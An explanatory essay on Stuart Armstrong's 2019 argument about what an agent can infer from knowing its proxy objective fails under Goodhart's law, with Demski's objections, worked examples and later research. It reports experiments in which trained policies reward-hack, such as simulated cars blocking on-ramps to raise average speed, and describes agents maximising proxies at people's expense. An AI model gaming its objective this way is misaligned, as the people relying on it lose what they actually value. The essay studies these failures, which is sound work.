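# Stuart Armstrong's "All I know is Goodhart": what an agent can infer from knowing that its proxy fails

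## Goodhart's law and what Armstrong claimed before October 2019

*All I know is Goodhart* is a short post that Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published in October 2019 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing AI alignment. In it, Armstrong asked what an agent can infer if it has a stand-in for its true objective and knows only that pursuing the stand-in as far as possible would turn out badly. The question came out of a dispute with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In 2018, and again in April 2019, Armstrong had argued that an agent can cope with a flawed objective if it properly accounts for its uncertainty about that objective. Demski replied in June 2019 that this is not enough.

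The dispute uses a few terms from decision theory. A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible course of history, with higher numbers for better ones. A *policy*, written π, specifies what the agent does in every situation that might come up. One policy can lead to many histories, so decision theorists judge it by its *expected utility*, the average utility of those histories weighted by their probabilities. The expected utility of π under the utility function U is written E(U|π). A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent starts with. *Conditioning* on a new fact means removing the possibilities that the fact excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one.

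U is the true utility, which the agent does not know, and V is the proxy, a simpler function that the agent has instead. The discrepancy W is U − V. An agent unsure which utility function is true can assign probabilities to several candidates and maximise their probability-weighted average, a *Bayesian mixture*.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, quotes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scott Garrabrant sorted the different things that can go wrong into four mechanisms in a blog post. David Manheim then helped write up the scheme as a paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)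 announced on its website in *New paper* (2018).

The simplest mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) is *regressional* Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the option with the highest score selects partly for the goal and partly for high noise, so the winner tends to be worse than its score. An *AISC team report* (2023) from the AI Safety Camp shows that even an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average for any fixed action, is too high on average for whichever action scores highest. Every inexact measure has this problem, though in the simple model a high score still usually goes with a high true value.

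*Extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that held under ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values of the proxy. The model may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve, or the world may behave differently at those extremes. For example, an instrument for measuring wind may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. *Causal* failure comes from the intervention itself. A teacher who alters the grades raises the measure of learning without anybody learning anything. In *adversarial* failure, other agents with their own goals exploit the measure. In one story, possibly a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

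### Putting the uncertainty into the utility

Many proposals for dealing with Goodhart's law abandon expected utility maximisation. Armstrong thought this premature. His 2018 post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* argues that ordinary maximisation can work well, provided the designers put everything they know, including what they know about their own ignorance, into the function the agent maximises.

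The argument is based on a small model with 1,005 variables that humans might care about. Each variable starts at 0 and cannot go below it. The agent knows that humans care about 5 particular variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on a variable raises that variable to √x, so returns diminish.

If the objective is the mean of the 5 known variables, the agent spends 200 on each, which brings each to about 14, and leaves the other thousand at zero. This is the classic Goodhart outcome, since a hundred things that people care about get nothing. But the designers knew about those hundred and left them out of the objective. The second objective is the mean of all 105 variables that matter. The agent cannot compute this mean, but it can compute the expected mean, in which each unknown variable counts for a tenth as much as a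 known one. Armstrong's third objective is the expected *minimum* of the 105. The table shows the best allocation under each objective in the simplest version of the model; the figures for the expected mean and the expected minimum follow from the square-root rule.

| Objective | Value of each known variable | Value of each unknown variable |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known variables | about 14 | 0 |
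| Expected mean of the 105 that matter | about 8 | about 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 that matter | about 1 | about 1 |

Armstrong then made the choice harder by declaring between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", or 40 times as hard to raise to a given value. (At least one of the hundred variables that matter is therefore not stiff.) Under the expected mean, the agent leaves the stiff variables barely above zero. Armstrong considered this result better than the original proxy's but still poor, because some of the stiff variables very probably matter and human value is "fragile", meaning that losing one component entirely may ruin the whole.

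Using the minimum builds that belief into the objective. When few variables are stiff, the agent bets that none of them matters and mainly raises the others. The bet gets worse as the number of stiff variables grows, and by about 40, humans almost certainly care about at least one. Beyond that point the agent has to raise all 1,005 variables together, and the level it can reach keeps falling as more of them become stiff. Armstrong found this behaviour much closer to what people would want, and added that a softened minimum, which allows some trade-offs between variables, would also work.

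The agent's uncertainty is the same under the expected mean and the expected minimum. In both cases it does not know which hundred variables count, and it gives each variable the same odds. But it protects the variables that take more resources to protect only under the expected minimum. Most of the caution in the model therefore comes from an assumption about the shape of human values, and little comes from uncertainty itself. This point came up again in the argument with Demski.

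Armstrong acknowledged the model's limitations. Someone has to supply the list of a thousand candidates. In the model, people want more of any variable they care about, whereas a real agent might suspect that people care about some quantity without knowing whether they want more or less of it. Asked in the comments how the model deals with adversarial agents, Armstrong answered, "It doesn't, not really." The model also doesn't cover values that change over time. One commenter raised extremal failure, where the relationship to a known variable changes under optimisation. Armstrong replied that this expectation could also be included in the utility, which would make the agent more conservative. Another commenter doubted that any agent could do the computation with a realistic number of variables.

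### The robot, the baby and the vases

Armstrong's next version of the claim, in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), begins by separating the AI case from the principal-agent problems economists usually study. Shareholders and a manager, for example, both know roughly what the shareholders want, but success is hard to measure, so the shareholders use a measurable proxy, such as the share price, to keep the manager's diverging interests in check. With an AI, the true utility U is hard to *define*, and the proxy is the AI's motive rather than a check on it. Designers can therefore give the AI their best guess at U together with a description of how wrong that guess may be. An objective that complicated would only give a manager, who knows more than the shareholders, more ways to cheat.

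The "closest unblocked strategy" of the title is what an AI tends to follow when designers patch a bad objective. If they tell it to avoid X, it does almost exactly what it would have done anyway, changing only enough to avoid X. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that moves on a grid and loses 1 point for every turn before it reaches a goal square. With no other penalty, it runs over a baby on the way. When the designers add a penalty of 100 points for running over babies, the robot avoids the baby but runs through some vases, which the designers also valued.

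The remedy is to treat the baby as one example of the things the robot should not crush, just as an image classifier treats its photographs of dogs as samples of a wider class. Armstrong put six types of unfamiliar object on the grid. The robot has learnt from human-labelled examples that humans value about one type in six, at a tenth of the value of a baby, so running over a valued object carries a penalty of 10. The best route then takes nine penalised turns and crosses two unknown objects, for an expected reward of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. The robot avoids most of the unfamiliar objects even though nobody has told it anything about those particular ones.

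This works only if the one-in-six figure is about right, but people are overconfident. Armstrong therefore supposed that humans, in hindsight, value one object type in three. They first estimate one in twelve, raise it to one in nine after the robot has smashed too much, then to one in six after repeated reminders that they always guess low, and stop there. The robot can see the pattern in these corrections, so it goes straight to one in three and risks only a single object. Armstrong hoped to extend this to other kinds of uncertainty, including kinds nobody has yet thought of, and concluded that if designers account for all of it properly, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

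A grid example is weak support for such a large claim. Armstrong granted that some human uncertainty might not fit into any model the AI has. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked in the comments how the AI would discover the mistake if its designers had wrongly given some kind of computation a value of zero, with no uncertainty. Armstrong replied that this part of the post was "more aspirational" than worked out. Dai also asked whether the uncertainty would ever go away, since an AI that keeps spending resources on values people might have, but don't, could waste an astronomical amount. Armstrong expected that some uncertainty would always remain and thought the loss worth accepting, because the likely alternative was maximising the wrong thing.

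### Demski's objections

Demski had once claimed, similarly, that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least regressional Goodhart. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew that claim and turned to Armstrong's version.

The most basic objection is that averaging many roughly correct utility functions yields another roughly correct function. If such functions are dangerous to maximise, it is unclear why the average should be safe. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but this is a difference of degree. As Demski explained in the comments, the candidate functions give similar scores to familiar plans, because the AI learnt them all from the same human feedback, but different scores to strange ones. A powerful maximiser will therefore search for a strange plan that many candidates happen to score extremely highly, and those scores will outweigh the very low scores from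 other candidates. Uncertainty between two goals does not produce a compromise either. An AI that gives even odds to paperclips and staples has no reason to make half of each; if one takes fewer resources to make, it may fill the universe with that one.

Armstrong did not really contest this. He ended his reply in the comments by proposing that they both agreed that extra information about the uncertainty can lessen Goodhart effects, though it is "not clear" whether it can remove them. This is much weaker than the April conclusion.

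Demski's next objection was that Bayesian methods usually need *realisability*, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. An AI is a small part of a much larger world, so no distribution it can actually use is likely to contain the exact truth about that world, or about human values, if there is such a thing as a true utility function at all. Without realisability a Bayesian agent can go on making the same error indefinitely. Demski wanted *calibration* as well, the ability to notice and correct systematic error. If options with an estimated value above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner marks such estimates down, whatever its prior. (Armstrong's robot, which outruns its designers' corrections, does something of the kind, as Demski noticed.)

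Armstrong fully agreed that the method needs realisability, and proposed to secure it by definition. In the research Armstrong was then doing, the desired utility function is whatever a specified process builds from human preferences. No independent standard exists by which the result could be wrong, so the right answer is among the candidates as long as the set of candidates is enormous. Armstrong added that the utility function need not cover every future problem in advance, as long as it can classify a problem as one when it arises. Demski was not persuaded, and suspected that a real system would have to do without so large a set and that a construction that never assumed realisability would be more robust. Armstrong's definition does secure the assumption, but it shifts the risk to the choice of process, because a bad process would make the wrong utility function correct by definition.

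To illustrate the last objection with numbers, suppose that every candidate utility runs from 0 to 1 and that the true one has a weight of 0.4 in the mixture. A plan that gives every candidate 0.5 scores 0.5. A plan that gives the true utility 0 and all the others 1 scores 0.6, so the agent prefers it. Only a weight above one half rules out a total sacrifice of the true utility, because the best plan for that utility alone would then score more than any plan that gives it 0. Demski allowed that this is the worst case, since plausible candidates ought to overlap a good deal with the true utility, but did not consider that overlap a guarantee. In principle, an agent could avoid the problem by maximising a weighted product of the candidates instead of their weighted sum, because it would then never find it worthwhile to drive one of them to zero.

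Armstrong answered that the one-half threshold holds only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If utility falls steeply whenever some key variable runs short, as in the 2018 model, then devoting a few resources to that variable raises expected utility a great deal, and the agent will probably not neglect it. Demski accepted that some further assumption was needed but was reluctant to make one about resources, and looked instead to the overlap between candidates learnt from the same data. Armstrong's reply seems right, but like the expected minimum, it relies on knowing something substantial about what human values are like.

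All the agents in these arguments know a lot. The agent in the 2018 model has a complete list of what might matter, the number of items that do, and a theory of how much harm losing them would do. The robot knows a rate and a price. Neither Armstrong nor Demski had settled how much of this knowledge an agent can do without. In October 2019, Armstrong considered the extreme case of an agent that knows nothing about the gap between its proxy and its true utility except that Goodhart's law applies, and asked whether knowing this would change what the agent does.

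## The argument of October 2019

The agent in *All I know is Goodhart* knows its proxy V exactly but has only a probability distribution over the discrepancy W, and so over the true utility U = V + W. Armstrong treated all three as specific functions with fixed scales. Decision theorists usually treat two utility functions as equivalent if they differ only by a shift or a positive scaling, since both rank policies the same way. That convention fails here because the ranking under V + W depends on how large W is compared with V.

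### From a possible error to a harmful one

Armstrong began with the weaker of the two claims that people call "Goodhart's law", that the proxy V may differ from the true utility. The true utility is V + W, where W is the unknown difference. If the agent knows only that the two may differ, and considers each W exactly as likely as −W, then the expected true utility of a policy π is E(V|π) plus the average of E(W|π) over every possible W. Each W cancels against −W, so that average is zero and the agent ranks policies by E(V|π) alone, just as it would if it had no doubts about the proxy.

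The stronger claim is that maximising the proxy does harm. To express it, Armstrong compared a default policy π0, such as doing nothing, with the proxy-maximising policy π∗V, which has the highest expected V of all. The strong Goodhart condition is

E(U|π0) > E(U|π∗V).

Replacing U with V + W and moving the V terms to the right gives a condition on W:

E(W|π0) − E(W|π∗V) > C, where C = E(V|π∗V) − E(V|π0).

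C is the amount of proxy value the agent gains by maximising V instead of following the default. It can't be negative, because no policy does better on V than π∗V. So the discrepancy has to favour the default by more than C.

The condition divides the possible discrepancies in two, and Armstrong called the set of those that satisfy it W+. Expected utility is linear in the utility function, so any weighted mixture of two discrepancies in W+ is also in W+, and the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides a many-dimensional space as a line divides a plane. If W is in W+, the left-hand side of the condition is above C for W and below −C for −W, so −W is excluded. If the left-hand side is between −C and C, both W and −W are excluded. W+ therefore holds at most half of the prior probability, and less than half if C is positive and the prior gives any weight to that middle band.

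The agent now conditions on the fact that W is in W+ and averages the discrepancies that remain:

W′ = Σ p(W)W / p(W+), with the sum taken over W+.

The corrected objective is V + W′. Armstrong observed that W′ is generally far from zero, so the agent no longer simply maximises the proxy.

The agent can never choose π∗V while π0 is available. For every discrepancy W left in W+, the candidate utility V + W ranks π0 above π∗V. V + W′ is a weighted average of these candidates, so it ranks the two policies the same way, and E(V + W′|π0) exceeds E(V + W′|π∗V). This step doesn't need the symmetric prior. Demski's objection that a mixture can sacrifice the true utility to the other candidates doesn't apply here, because all the candidates agree on this comparison. The agent need not follow the default π0, though, because it chooses whichever policy scores highest on V + W′.

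### The nail factory

Armstrong's example is a nail factory. The true utility U counts the nails it makes, while the proxy V counts every straight piece of metal. A powerful agent that maximises V takes over more and more of the world's metal production, and the number of metal pieces rises while the number of nails collapses. If W = U − V, the mirror-image candidate is U′ = V − W = 2V − U, or twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. The runaway factory scores very highly under U′. Armstrong argued that people who invoke Goodhart's law do not seriously consider that they might want anything like U′, and that this breaks the symmetry between W and −W.

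The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the post.

| Policy | Metal pieces (V) | Nails (U) | Mirror candidate (U′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Maximal | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |

If U and U′ are equally likely, their average is V, so the agent picks the maximal policy and ends up with no nails. The strong Goodhart condition then requires the default to beat the maximal policy. This holds for U, which is 100 under the default and 0 under the maximal policy, but not for U′, which is 100 under the default and 2,000,000 under the maximal policy. For U, the discrepancy W falls from 0 under the default to −1,000,000 under the maximal policy, a drop slightly larger than C, which is 999,900. Once U′ is ruled out, the agent maximises U by picking the moderate policy, which yields 900 nails.

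The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because with only two candidates, ruling one out reveals the truth. A realistic prior leaves a great many discrepancies in W+, and the agent may learn little from them about policies other than π0 and π∗V. Armstrong accepted that the effect "isn't enough to converge on a good U" and that the agent would need other information for that.

### Stronger agents and impossible priors

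Armstrong also noticed that the restriction depends on how capable the agent is. A more powerful agent achieves a higher E(V|π∗V), which raises C, so W must meet a higher threshold. The most powerful agents would then face the strongest restrictions on what the true utility can be. This is attractive because their mistakes matter most.

More power does not tighten the restriction for every prior. It also changes which policy π∗V is, so the higher threshold applies to a different comparison. Suppose every possible discrepancy is a multiple of the proxy, W = kV. The left-hand side of the condition is then −kC, and the condition reduces to k < −1 for any positive C, so extra power rules out no further discrepancies. The restriction tightens only if the discrepancies in the prior tend to grow more slowly than the proxy.

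Whether the strong Goodhart condition is true depends on the agent's capability. Suppose the factory can make at most 1,000 pieces of metal. Its proxy-maximising policy is now the moderate one, which produces 900 nails, compared with 100 under the default policy, so the condition is false. If the designers assert it anyway, they rule out both U and U′, and the agent has nothing left to maximise. Armstrong suggested that for limited agents π∗V could be a "miraculous" policy, in which things go unexpectedly well. The small factory would then apply the condition to a policy of making a million pieces, which it cannot carry out. It would discard U′, keep U, and correctly make 1,000 pieces.

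The small factory's trouble is an instance of a general limit on conditioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, conditioning on surprising evidence can greatly raise a credence, but not one that starts at zero. If the prior gives W+ no probability, the formula for W′ divides by zero. This can easily happen when designers are confident in their proxy. If they are certain that V is never wrong by more than 10 for any history, the left-hand side of the condition cannot exceed 20, and the argument fails for any agent that can gain 20 or more on the proxy. More powerful agents have a larger C, which makes this failure more likely. Armstrong's argument therefore requires a prior that allows errors larger than half of what the agent might gain on V.

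### When maximising the proxy is worse than the default

The derivation does not show that the strong Goodhart condition is true. Armstrong took the condition from the ordinary meaning of Goodhart's law. Later work offers some reasons to believe it in particular settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a world with several attributes that people value and limited resources to divide among them. The proxy covers only some of the attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor. In their example, a system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, and every floor is zero,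 maximising it raises those two to about 7 each and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.

Their first theorem explains why. If maximising the proxy leads to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the agent could lower a missing attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This alone doesn't show that the final state is bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a *compactness* condition. Roughly, moving in any direction from a feasible state that meets a chosen standard of utility eventually leads to states that are either infeasible or below that standard. They proved that under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided the minimum of a missing attribute is low enough.

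The philosopher Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. An example with two features, happiness x and beauty y, shows why it is too weak. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below zero, and the feasible states are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. This set is compact, and maximising the proxy leads to a state with no beauty and a true utility of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world starts with 3 of each feature, for a utility of 6, but a small gain if it starts with 2 of each, for a utility of 4. The theorem guarantees harm only when the floors are low enough, and a floor of zero is too high here.

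Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every state meets a low enough standard. The feasible states extend downward without limit once the floors are set aside, as the definition requires, so the set of good-enough states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the proxy does the same damage as before. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer bounded utilities, since unbounded ones cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty.

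Neth's weaker replacement, Minimal Balance, requires only that every best feasible state keeps some feature missing from the proxy above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the optimum, but it may still improve on the present. Neth's stronger principle, *Actual Balance*, supplies the comparison with the present that the strong Goodhart condition needs. It holds when some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present state.

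Together with the first theorem, this implies that proxy maximisation ends in a state worse than the present one. If the default policy preserves the present state, this is the strong Goodhart condition. Neth calls the difference between the two states the *actual proxy loss*, which corresponds to the gap between E(U|π0) and E(U|π∗V). In the example, Actual Balance holds from a start of 3 and 3, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from a start of 2 and 2.

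Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion, but designers can have reason to accept it without knowing the true utility function. They only need to believe that the world now contains some of a thing the proxy leaves out, and that no gain elsewhere would make up for losing it entirely. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Many more papers might be worth a small drop in the significance of each, but no number of papers would make up for making them all insignificant. The principle also still holds under any change to the utility function that keeps states in the same order, so it does not depend on an exact scale, whereas Armstrong's corrected objective does because it adds W′ to V.

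The theorem describes only the final state, not how soon the harm begins. It also covers only proxies that leave something out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can be disastrous even if it leaves nothing out. One of their examples is a railway junction with four possible settings. Humans value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. If a proxy matches the first three values but assigns 1.0 to the crash, an agent that maximises it will choose the crash. With any other setting as the default, the strong Goodhart condition holds. They prove that in a finite world where humans consider no state perfect, any training process that permits even one wrong value can let such a proxy through. The proof does not show how likely training is to produce one.

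Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, link the harm to the agent's capability. Their baseline is the best policy an agent could choose knowing nothing about its environment or its designers' preferences. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than this baseline unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there harmlessly, while a superintelligent one pursuing an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world. This supports Armstrong's focus on powerful agents. However, the main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and human preferences are surely more regular than that. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes, but not between them.

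Experiments have produced the same inequality. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. They also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy. Otherwise, the definition would cover absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Armstrong's condition lacks this requirement, so it holds for a useless proxy as well as for a good one optimised too far.

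Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The language-model test used a small model of human preferences as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

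| Environment | Base policy | Policy trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The proxy-trained policy did worse in all five. But earlier researchers had already used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators as examples of reward hacking, so these results are poor evidence of how often the condition holds for proxies in general.

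## The replies and how far one fact reaches

The strong Goodhart condition compares only two policies, the default π0 and the proxy-maximising policy π∗V. One commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* pointed out that an agent that has learnt to avoid π∗V can look for a third policy with nearly the same proxy value and similar faults. The condition gives the agent reason to avoid that policy only if the policy's discrepancy tends to be low when that of π∗V is low. If the prior allows any function as a discrepancy, the two discrepancies may be only weakly related. Armstrong granted the point: "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

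### A near-copy of the forbidden policy

A small calculation, which neither Armstrong nor the commenters made, shows that the seriousness of the objection depends on the prior. Suppose the default has a proxy value of 0, π∗V has 10, and a near-copy of π∗V has 9.9. Suppose also that the three policies' expected discrepancies are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, chosen so that the default's discrepancy minus that of π∗V has a standard deviation of 10.

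C is 10 here, so the strong Goodhart condition requires this difference to exceed 10, which had a prior probability of about 16%. When it does, the difference averages about 15.3. By symmetry, half of this raises the agent's estimate of the default and half lowers its estimate of π∗V. The table shows the resulting values of V + W′ when the near-copy's discrepancy is independent of π∗V's and when the two have a correlation of 0.5.

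| Policy | Proxy value | Corrected value, no correlation | Corrected value, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| π∗V | 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Near-copy | 9.9 | 9.9 | 6.1 |

With no correlation, the agent picks the near-copy, so the condition lowers the agent's proxy value by a tenth of a point and changes almost nothing else. The default overtakes the near-copy once the correlation rises above about 0.30.

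In this model, the corrected value of any policy with the same spread is its proxy value plus 7.6 times the difference between two correlations, that of its discrepancy with the default's minus that of its discrepancy with π∗V's. The designers therefore have to decide which policies go wrong in similar ways. This is easy for near-copies, since two plans that differ by a few pieces of metal must be about equally bad. It is harder for plans that reach a high proxy value by different routes. If seizing the world's steel mills and melting down its railways are unrelated in the prior, a warning about the first doesn't lower the corrected value of the second.

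The size of the errors that the designers expect also matters. If the standard deviation is 100 instead of 10, the default's corrected value rises to about 43, and it beats the near-copy even if the errors are uncorrelated. The switch comes at a standard deviation of about 16. The condition raises the agent's estimate of the default, and raises it more when the agent had less trust in its proxy. So a guess about the scale of the error can determine whether the agent does nothing or carries out a nearly maximal plan.

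As a repair, the commenter suggested assuming that the default beats every policy that does "too well" on V, which would deal with the near-copy. The commenter also suspected that this might be a very complicated way of specifying a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough result instead of the best one. That seems fair, because the designers would have to set the threshold for "too well", and most of the protection would come from that threshold.

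### Knowing what the proxy leaves out

Another commenter used an example to argue that an agent cannot work out when to stop raising its proxy just from knowing Goodhart's law. True utility is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so nobody has noticed that it matters, and the proxy is x alone. At the start x is 2 and true utility is 22. Raising x to 10 uses up spare resources and lifts true utility to 30. But x and y draw on the same pool, and x + y can be at most 20, so each further unit of x removes a unit of y. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and true utility has fallen to 20, below the initial 22.

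The commenter supposed the agent knows that its utility function is a sum of linear terms, that one term is missing and that the limit on resources is linear. The right stopping point could still be anywhere. The agent shouldn't start if the resource pool is already fully used, and it should never stop if the pool is unlimited or if the missing good is worth less than x.

The agent can infer more than this from the strong Goodhart condition, though the commenter didn't work it through. Suppose the agent knows that y is the missing good and can observe its amount, but doesn't know its weight k. The default is worth 2 + 10k and the proxy-maximising policy is worth 20. The condition requires 2 + 10k to exceed 20, so k is greater than 1.8. Raising x to 10 doesn't reduce y. Beyond that, each extra unit of x means losing y worth more than 1.8 units of utility, so the agent should stop at exactly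 x = 10.

Every weight that the condition allows gives this answer, so the agent's prior over k hardly matters as long as it doesn't rule out the truth. Both of the cases in which the agent should never stop have disappeared, because in both of them maximising x would beat the default. (If the agent can also raise y directly, it should instead spend the whole pool on y, for a true utility of 40.)

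The commenter's conclusion does hold for an agent that cannot identify y. Such an agent learns only that something worth more than 18 units of x is lost as x rises from 2 to 20. It cannot tell whether the losses begin at once or near the end. Armstrong's one fact can therefore help an agent a great deal if the agent already has a description of what its proxy omits, as the agents in Armstrong's earlier posts did.

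### Where the prior comes from

The commenter who built the example had asked how an AI that knows only its proxy could estimate the probabilities of the discrepancies. Doing so seems to require knowledge of the true utility function that is somehow missing from the proxy. The programmers could work out W′ and build V + W′ into the AI. But W′ depends on how capable the agent is, so for an AI that modifies itself, they would need to know W′ as a function of capability. The commenter thought this was risky.

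Armstrong answered neither question in his reply. He corrected a premise instead, saying that maximising a proxy does harm for the kinds of things humans typically care about, not for utility functions in general, and that this is "the extra info we have". The near-copy calculation suggests that the questions deserved an answer, since both the scale of the prior and its correlations can change the decision. The post's title is a little misleading, because the agent knows Goodhart's law and also has a probability for every way its proxy might be wrong.

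After Armstrong's remark, commenters discussed why humans should be a special case. One explanation was that people have already made their world much better, by their own standards, than a random arrangement would be. Extreme optimisation takes the world outside the conditions in which the proxy was learnt, where its effects on human values are more or less random, and random changes to an unusually good state usually make it worse. Another commenter thought the starting point didn't matter, because an agent with the wrong goal takes resources and power away from people whether or not they have much to lose. For example, if people valued only seeing red, and red was hard to find, a slightly misdirected agent would show red to itself and leave them with none.

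The second explanation is probably the better account of why misdirected agents are dangerous, but the strong Goodhart condition measures loss relative to the default policy. People who hardly ever see red under that policy lose very little when the agent takes over. They miss out on nearly everything they could have had, but the condition doesn't measure that.

The question of what the agent must already know came up again in March 2022, among readers of *Why Agent Foundations?*. This post argues that Goodhart failures are avoidable if the formal definition of a goal is exactly right. Its example is a device that might leak secrets through a radio signal. If engineers ensure only that the signal has zero correlation with the device's internal activity, an adversary can still extract information with subtler statistics. Ensuring zero *mutual information* prevents this, because the signal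 then reveals nothing about that activity.

One reader recommended Armstrong's posts to anyone who thought Goodhart effects inevitable, and added that an AI can learn something about the structure of people's preferences from their fear of such effects. Another objected that the method requires the true value function or, equivalently, the proxy and its exact difference from the true function. This misdescribes the October 2019 argument, in which the agent doesn't know the difference and averages over a probability distribution of possible differences. A fairer objection would be that the average is useful only if the distribution already contains a good deal of accurate information about human values.

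The radio example also shows when the strong Goodhart condition would do damage. If designers have found an exact definition of what they want, π∗V is the best policy, and an agent that believes the condition holds will avoid that policy.

### Measurement and mechanisms

Gordon Worley doubted that anyone can write down the discrepancy. Worley argued that people can learn about the true utility only by measuring it, and there may be no way to compare the measurement with the true utility itself. Worley's example was a personal sense of beauty. An AI could learn a "beauty function" from Worley's choices and check it against a finite number of Worley's judgements. But each judgement is a report about the sense of beauty, so the check compares one measurement with another.

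Armstrong answered that even here, knowing that the measure fails in extreme circumstances is "much better than nothing". This seems right, because the argument doesn't require the agent to compute W. But it does require W to exist and to be on the same scale as V, and Worley's doubt applies to that too.

David Manheim thought the discussion conflated several mechanisms. Manheim read the post as being about regressional Goodhart, the selection of noise along with value. Worley's example seemed to Manheim to involve a causal effect, since repeated questions can change the answers, and perhaps an adversarial one if the AI chooses questions to exploit a person's biases. If the sample of judgements is fixed in advance, much of the remaining problem is the ordinary difficulty of inferring a whole function from a few of its values.

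Manheim's label fits the first half of Armstrong's argument, where errors in either direction are equally likely, better than it fits the strong Goodhart condition. Under simple regressional Goodhart, the top-scoring option is disappointing but usually still good, whereas under the strong condition it is worse than the default. The nail factory example is closer to extremal Goodhart.

### Why the agent cannot distrust its final choice

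Another exchange concerned the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the highest of several estimates to be too high. A commenter noted that the Bayesian correction for it lowers uncertain estimates more than reliable ones. If every option is equally uncertain, the correction leaves their order unchanged and the agent still maximises the proxy. Armstrong agreed that the two lines of reasoning are connected. They differ, however, when the options are equally uncertain. In the near-copy calculation, all three policies are equally uncertain, yet the default moves from last place to second because the condition names two specific policies.

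The agent suspects the policy that scores highest on its proxy. Nobody asked in 2019 whether it should also suspect π1, the policy that scores highest on the corrected objective. The agent's expected true utility is E(V + W′|π), and π1 maximizes it, so the agent estimates that π1 is at least as good as the default. It therefore can't be certain that the true utility ranks the default above π1. If it were certain, it would reject π1 just as it rejects π∗V.

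The agent can still think π1 is *probably* worse. If there is a 90% chance that π1 is 1 point worse than the default and a 10% chance that it is 20 points better, it is 1.1 points better on average.

The designers could then assert the condition for π1 too. The agent would condition again, give up π1 and choose another policy, about which they could make the same assertion. Each assertion might be true. But if the agent has a finite number of policies and the designers never stop, only the default is left, so the general warning "whatever you choose by optimising will be worse than the default" is in effect an instruction to follow the default. If they stop earlier, the agent fully trusts its latest corrected objective and maximises it as hard as it would have maximised V. Demski's objection to maximising a Bayesian mixture then applies to every comparison the designers haven't settled.

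### How many bits a safe objective needs

Armstrong's remark about a single bit was a joke, but it's possible to ask how many bits would be enough. Marklund and colleagues gave a formula for the least information about the true reward that a very capable agent's proxy must contain if the result is to meet a chosen safety threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / a.

Here a is the *attainability* of outcomes. For any one outcome, this is the best chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment has of bringing the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might be in. The bound uses the most attainable outcome. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value that an agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal. (Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one with the threshold as its probability of heads and the other with roughly the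 arbitrary goal's value.)

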